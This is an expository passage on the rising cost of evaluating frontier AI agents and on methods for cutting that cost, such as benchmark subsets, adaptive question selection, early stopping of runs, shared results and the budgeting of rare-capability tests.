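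Some projects are too expensive to repeat. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude build a C compiler for about $20,000. One success shows that a model can do the job, but gives almost no information about how often it would succeed.

### What a larger budget buys

Evaluators can limit the cost by capping the tokens or dollars an agent may use, but the score then depends on the cap. Arnal and colleagues recorded the cost of each successful run, so they could calculate from one set of runs how many problems each model had solved within any budget up to $200. Publishing the whole curve of problems solved against budget is much more informative than publishing only the score at the limit, because the ranking of two models can change with the budget.

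A very small budget can change what a test measures. Of 230 problems from *AutoformBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could use tools and revise its work, and six when it had to answer in a single response without tools.

Spending more on reasoning doesn't always raise the score, though. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and found no improvement in 21. (Their abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties.) Many of these comparisons rest on single runs over a few dozen tasks, so some of the results could be due to chance. The "high" setting for Claude models was also only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

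Cui and colleagues found that the effect of extra reasoning depends on whether the agent can look up evidence. When GPT-5.5 could do so, going from no extra reasoning to high effort raised its score from 51 to 74 and its token use from 97,000 to 174,000 a task. When it had only a fixed summary of the evidence, the same change lowered its score from 43 to 26.

Scaffolds also affect the cost. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 in another cost $171 and completed 42%. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this ninefold gap to the scaffold, but the models differ too, and Sonnet 4 might have been expensive in either scaffold. Choosing the cheaper scaffold may also change the score, as with Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3.

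### Cheaper models, dearer records

Falling prices might seem likely to solve the problem. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured two trends that pull in opposite directions. They multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025, then fitted

$$\ln(\text{price of running the benchmark})=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score})+\beta_2 t$$

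where $t$ is time in years and the logit is $\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$. The coefficient $\beta_2$ gives the change in price for a fixed score. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
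| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

The estimate for software uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Record-holders tend to be larger and to reason for longer, which outweighed the fall in price per token. If a record-holder costs $1,000 to test, then at these rates getting the same score a year later would cost $100 to $200, while testing the new record-holder would cost $3,000 to $18,000. The second range is rough because the paper's regressions include only five to seven data points from record-holders per benchmark. The data also end in 2025 and leave out the newest long agent tests.

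Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on GPQA-Diamond among the best-value models was about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. A forecaster who extrapolates from such scores may therefore be assuming that spending will keep rising. But adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven record-setting results, so the evidence that budgets explain the record scores is weak.

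Safety evaluators can't wait for prices to fall, because they need to know what a new model can do before many people have it. Cottier suggests in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. He adds that the same abilities soon become cheap enough for many more people to use, so evaluators who skip the expensive tests may get little warning.

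### Who can pay

A study can still be cheap if its tasks are short. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), an unfunded study, tested six current models on a guessing game. The 408 games cost $363, plus about $68 for discarded runs and trials. Time was a bigger obstacle than money, since two of the models took 20 hours or more to finish.

Broad tests of agents need institutional money. HAL had grants from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and OpenAI gave it free use of its models. Anthropic by default limited even its highest tier of customers to $5,000 of spending a month, so larger evaluations needed its approval as well as money. Outside evaluators therefore depend on the companies they evaluate for access and sometimes for credits, and a less cooperative company could make a study like HAL much harder. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed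 OpenAI's support, and nothing in their results suggests that it influenced them.

Developers can afford tests that most outsiders can't, so the public has to rely on developers' reports. Hugging Face argues that academics, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical skill. Gundlach and colleagues say that high costs have helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which can afford to test many models but publish only some of what they learn. If evaluators skip the most expensive models on the longest tests, as HAL did, capability indices will also have little data on the results that forecasters need most.

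Developers could pay outsiders to do the work, and some already do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can switch to another after a harsh report, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. It draws alternatives from other industries where companies fund assessments without controlling them, for example through sliding-scale fees or review committees independent of the sponsors.

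## Reducing the number and length of evaluation runs

An evaluator with a fixed budget can ask each model fewer questions, give the full test to fewer models, or stop runs early. Each option replaces some measurements with predictions, which are usually based on how earlier models behaved.

### A fixed subset of questions

Many questions in a large benchmark separate models in much the same way, so a few can stand in for the rest. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe how a method called Anchor Points chooses them:

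1. Collect the results of some earlier models, the *source models*, on every question.
2. Group questions that the same source models tend to get right.
3. Keep the most central question in each group.
4. Test a new model on those questions only, and weight each result by the size of its group.

Suppose 100 questions fall into groups of 60, 30 and 10. If a new model gets the central question right in the first and third groups but wrong in the second, its estimated score is 60 + 0 + 10 = 70%.

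*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) instead uses item response theory and groups questions by their fitted difficulty and slope. It also estimates the new model's ability from its answers, predicts how the model would do on the remaining questions, and combines that prediction with the weighted average.

Hugging Face reports that *tinyBenchmarks* cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. In *Anchor Points*, 1 to 30 examples were enough to rank 87 model-prompt combinations on GLUE, an older language benchmark.

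Most of the 140-fold reduction in MMLU questions comes from the size of the test. A random sample of 400 questions is 35 times smaller than the full test, and its average error is about 2 points for a model that scores 50%. *tinyBenchmarks* reports that random sampling needed more than 400 MMLU questions to match 100 carefully chosen ones, so selection contributed a factor of about four. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 questions, selection contributed a factor of two.

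### Screening before the full test

An evaluator looking for the best of 30 models doesn't need a precise score for the worst. Flash-HELM, a procedure by Perlitz and colleagues for the HELM benchmark, first tests every model using little computation, then uses more only on the leading candidates. According to Hugging Face, they found that the ranking stayed nearly the same with 100 to 200 times less computation. With even less, the procedure could still sort models into rough groups.

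The saving depends on how many questions the finalists answer. Testing 30 models on 10,000 questions each would take 300,000 answers. If three finalists answer every question, they account for 30,000 of those, so the saving can't exceed a factor of ten. A hundredfold saving would leave 3,000 answers, an average of 100 per model.

A good model can also fail the screen by chance. If two models with true scores of 55% and 45% each answer a separate random sample of 100 questions, the weaker one scores higher about 8% of the time. Evaluators should therefore keep several models after the first round, especially when the scores near the cut-off are close.

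### Questions chosen for each model

Computerised exams for people often choose each question according to the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, do the same for language models. They measure how much a question reveals about a model's ability with *Fisher information*:

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j),\qquad p_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

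Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$, $a_j$ is its slope, and $p_j$ is the model's chance of answering it correctly. If the questions are independent given ability, their information can be summed, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum. The table assumes a slope of 1.

| Chance of a correct answer | Chance for a model 0.5 units stronger | Information | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
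|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 80% | 87% | 0.16 | 70 |
| 95% | 97% | 0.0475 | 234 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.0099 | 1,123 |

The stronger model is 12 percentage points more likely than the first model to correctly answer a question that the first model gets right half the time, but only 2 points more likely on a question that the first model gets right 95% of the time. Both models will usually answer the easier question correctly, so the evaluator learns little from it. The harder question gives about five times as much information.

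Hofmann and colleagues first estimated the difficulty and slope of every question from the public results of 102 models. Every new model starts with the same question. After each answer, the software re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused question with the most information at that level. It stops after a set number of questions, or when the standard error is small enough. For one model on HellaSwag, that took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

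The researchers tested the method on checkpoints of six models, using six benchmarks. They used a checkpoint's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With 10 adaptively chosen questions, the predicted rank was off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for 10 random questions. With 50 adaptive questions, the average error was 8.8 places, slightly lower than the 9.1 places with 500 random questions.

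Adaptive selection also avoids many mislabelled questions, because a question with a wrong answer key usually has a shallow slope. In sets of 100 MMLU questions, random sampling picked an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, and adaptive selection picked 0.01.

All the test models were still in pretraining, so these results may not apply to finished assistants. Choosing questions one at a time would also slow down an agent evaluation, because each task has to finish before the software can pick the next.

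### Mid-difficulty tasks for agents

Ndzomga applies the same principle to agents without adapting the test to each one. The method keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of their attempts. Ndzomga tested it on eight benchmarks with 33 scaffolds, each time choosing the tasks without using results from the agents being tested.

On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, the method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making the test 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Hugging Face rounds this to between 2 and 3.5. The average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.93 when the agent's scaffold was new and 0.95 when the agent came later than those used to select the tasks. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. On Terminal-Bench, random subsets of the same size did just as well on average. Selection helped much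 more on CoreBench Hard, where about 14 selected tasks gave a correlation of 0.90, compared with an average of 0.78 for random subsets.

The eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four suitable tasks out of 65, and the correlation there fell to 0.74.

Agent tests can be shortened less than static ones, mainly because they have far fewer tasks to begin with. If an evaluator needs about 100 tasks for a useful estimate, MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions can be cut 140-fold, but GAIA's 165 tasks can be cut by less than half. HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 tasks, so a hundredfold cut is impossible.

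Success on one agent task is also a weak predictor of success on another. The average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench. These correlations are low partly because most HAL results come from single attempts, which are noisy. A subset of tasks has to work for new scaffolds as well as new models. Each remaining task still needs a full rollout, though the cost may fall proportionally more than the number of tasks if the method removes hard tasks on which agents spend a lot of money before failing.

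### Stopping a run early

*EarlyEval* shortens individual rollouts. In one run that Shi and colleagues describe, a coding agent made its only source code change, which was correct, at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing. An observer with the reference solution could have recorded a success at step 23, about halfway through the run.

To automate this judgement, the researchers collected more than 21,000 finished runs by earlier agents. They cut each run into partial runs, one for every step, and labelled these with the full run's outcome. They then trained two classifiers on the partial runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The inputs include how often the agent repeats an action, which errors it has encountered, and the text of its commands.

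During a new run, both classifiers give a probability after every step. If either probability reaches a preset threshold, the software stops the run and records the predicted outcome. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

Shi and colleagues tested each agent with classifiers trained only on other agents' runs. For Terminal-Bench, they also removed from the training data every run that used the same model as the tested agent, or every run that used the same scaffold.

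| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen model | 0.90 | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen scaffold | 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

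The researchers recommend these thresholds, except the one in the 0.75 row. They picked the lowest thresholds that kept the error near 2 points on these same agents, so someone who sets a threshold in advance may see larger errors. Rank correlations with the full results were between 0.96 and 0.99.

Early stopping is biased against the best agents, which the average error does not show. In all four recommended settings, the change in score from early stopping was 0.6 to 1.5 points less favourable for the top three agents than for the average agent. On Terminal-Bench with the unseen-model rule, one leading agent lost 4.6 points. Strong agents may recover from situations in which most earlier agents failed, and the classifiers have few examples of such recoveries.

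Evaluators could combine early stopping with selecting mid-difficulty tasks, but the combined savings may be smaller than the separate savings suggest. The most predictable outcomes probably come from very easy and very hard tasks, which the selection has already removed. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for repeated tests during development and full runs for published scores.

### When the new model is stronger

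Evaluators most want to save money on the newest models, which are also the most expensive to run. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests whether benchmark scores for such models can be predicted accurately from fewer data. It compares 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. One experiment randomly splits the models into source models, whose full results are known, and new models, whose scores are predicted. The other uses the weakest half as source models and the strongest 30% as new models. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

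| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| *tinyBenchmarks*, blended estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression learns from the source models how to convert answers on the sample into a full score. It is very accurate for models similar to the source models, but its error more than quadruples for stronger ones, and asking four times as many questions barely reduces the error. If every source model scored between 20% and 60%, the regression has no example of a model that scores 85%. The blended estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* didn't fail this badly, but it no longer did better than a plain random sample.

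The method in the last row, *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, uses the source models only to correct the sample average. It first learns to predict the new model's result on each question from the source models' results. Then it calculates

$$\text{estimate}=\bar{s}_{\text{sample}}+\frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{g}_{\text{rest}}-\bar{g}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions in the benchmark, $n$ is the number in the sample, $\bar{s}_{\text{sample}}$ is the model's real average on the sample, and the two $\bar{g}$ terms are average predictions. Suppose a model scores 60% on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the predictions average 58% on those 50 and 62% on the rest. The sample was probably a little too hard, so the estimate rises by 0.95 × 4 to 63.8%. If the source models are no guide to the new one, the predictions barely vary between questions and the correction is close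 to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also state that a random sample with twice as many questions is more accurate than every method, even for similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 questions had an error of 4.0. For similar models, however, the best method with 50 questions had a lower error (2.7 points) than 100 random questions (3.3 points).

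Bowyer and colleagues later found the same weakness in their own method, which improved on earlier ones by selecting questions that were informative about the total score but didn't duplicate each other. It tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest, and they advise against using it on models far outside the range of the source models. For stronger models, they too found that a correction method of this kind worked best. If a forecaster used compressed scores that underestimate each new leading model, progress would seem to slow down when it hadn't.

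The adaptive test has a related problem with questions that none of the 102 source models answered correctly. Hofmann and colleagues cannot tell how hard these questions are, so they give all of them the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these questions, and the test can no longer measure that model's ability finely until someone refits the difficulties with newer models.

A new model can also differ from the source models without being stronger. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* argues that fixed subsets rely on new models answering much as the source models did, which often isn't true. It therefore builds a separate subset for each model.

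The evidence in favour of compression comes from less demanding tests. The method in *tinyBenchmarks* still worked on later models from a three-month period, but those models may not have been much stronger than their predecessors. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) builds its subsets from five models per benchmark and tests them on different models, across 70 benchmarks. This keeps the test models' answers out of the selection, but testing whether the subsets work for frontier models also requires test models stronger than the original five.

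### Rankings, scores and rare successes

A subset of a benchmark can preserve the ranking of agents while predicting their scores poorly. Ndzomga found this for agents that used a new scaffold. The best selection method for each benchmark still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but the R-squared for their scores fell from 0.90 to 0.65, and it was negative on Online Mind2Web. Ndzomga therefore recommends using a reduced test to publish either rankings alone or predicted full scores with confidence intervals.

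For forecasters, who need scores, a random sample with a stated margin of error is safer than a subset tuned on old models.

Neither approach is suitable for finding rare capabilities. Mid-difficulty selection removes tasks that few agents have solved, because those tasks do little to rank agents. When Ndzomga kept only the hardest tasks, the average rank correlation dropped to 0.64. But a safety team may care most about the first success on one of those tasks.

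Early stopping can hide such successes too. On Toolathlon, the recommended threshold ended 27.6% of runs as failures, but 3.4% of those would have succeeded, which is about one in 100 of all runs. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts could therefore have no recorded successes.

### Reusing results

All these methods except plain random sampling need earlier models' results on individual questions or tasks, but most evaluators publish only totals. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must complete a full benchmark before task selection becomes reliable, and about fifteen before it is stable. If evaluators shared the detailed results of those runs, others would not have to pay to repeat them.

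*Every Eval Ever*, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for sharing evaluation results. According to Hugging Face, it includes standard fields, software that checks submissions, and converters for the output of popular testing programs such as HELM and Inspect AI. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public repository. Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all compression methods combined. That seems too strong, because using every result twice halves its cost per use, and selecting tasks of medium difficulty saves about as much when evaluating agents.

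Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish one row for each combination of agent and task, with the outcome, model, scaffold and date. Hugging Face adds the prompt, the random seed and full logs. Problems such as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are reasons to record more:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and date | A provider may change the model behind a name |
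| Scaffold version, prompt and tools | The same model can score 63% or 99.9% |
| Reasoning setting and limits on tokens, money and time | A higher limit can raise the score |
| Task identifier and benchmark version | Others can remove faulty tasks and recalculate |
| Result and seed of every attempt | An average hides how reliable the model is |
| Full transcript and grading record | Others can check for cheating or train an early-stopping classifier |
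| Input, cached and output tokens | Others can recalculate the cost at new prices |

Transcripts also contain solutions, and developers could train on them, so operators may prefer to give some of them only to other evaluators.

Shared results can also help when models have taken different tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing scores on 133 benchmarks from existing scores, and uses disagreement between its predictors to flag predictions that may be unreliable. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes predictions from the text of earlier models' answers, even if no two models answered the same questions. Evaluators who save only scores can't use this method. Both kinds of prediction can help evaluators decide which tests to run first, but a new model may differ from all the models with saved results.

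### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator has $10,000 and wants to find the best of ten agents, estimate its success rate on tasks it can't have memorised, and check for one rare but dangerous ability. A rollout costs $2, close to HAL's average. An existing benchmark has 200 tasks, 80 of them of medium difficulty. Writing and checking a new task costs $100.

| Stage | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
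| Screening | 10 agents, 80 existing mid-difficulty tasks, one attempt each | $1,600 |
| New tasks | 60 tasks written, then 3 agents with three attempts at each | $7,080 |
| Repeated runs | Best agent, 330 attempts at each of 2 dangerous tasks | $1,320 |

Running all ten agents on the full benchmark would cost $4,000, so the screening stage saves $2,400. The evaluator can use early stopping during screening because only the ranking matters at that stage. If an agent solves nearly all 80 tasks, the tasks are not of medium difficulty for that agent, and the evaluator should run it on the full benchmark.

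In the second stage, writing tasks costs far more than running agents, which makes some repetition worthwhile. With $B$ and $V$ again standing for the variation between tasks and between attempts at one task, the most efficient number of attempts is

$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}\times\frac{w}{M\,c}}$$

where $w$ is the cost of writing a task, $M$ is the number of agents and $c$ is the price of a rollout. With $B$ = 0.167 and $V$ = 0.083, as in the example based on GPT-5's results, $k^*$ is 2.9. Three attempts at each of 60 tasks give a 95% margin of error of about 11 points for each agent. For the same money, one attempt at each of 66 tasks or ten at each of 44 would give about 12.

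An 11-point margin is wide. Running each of the three agents once on each of the 200 existing tasks would narrow it to 7 points and cost only $1,200. The new tasks are worth their price only if the evaluator has reason to think the agents' developers trained on the existing ones.

The third stage needs runs without early stopping. If the agent's true success rate on a dangerous task is 1%, 330 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success, whereas 20 attempts have an 18% chance. If all 330 fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.9% with that scaffold and budget.
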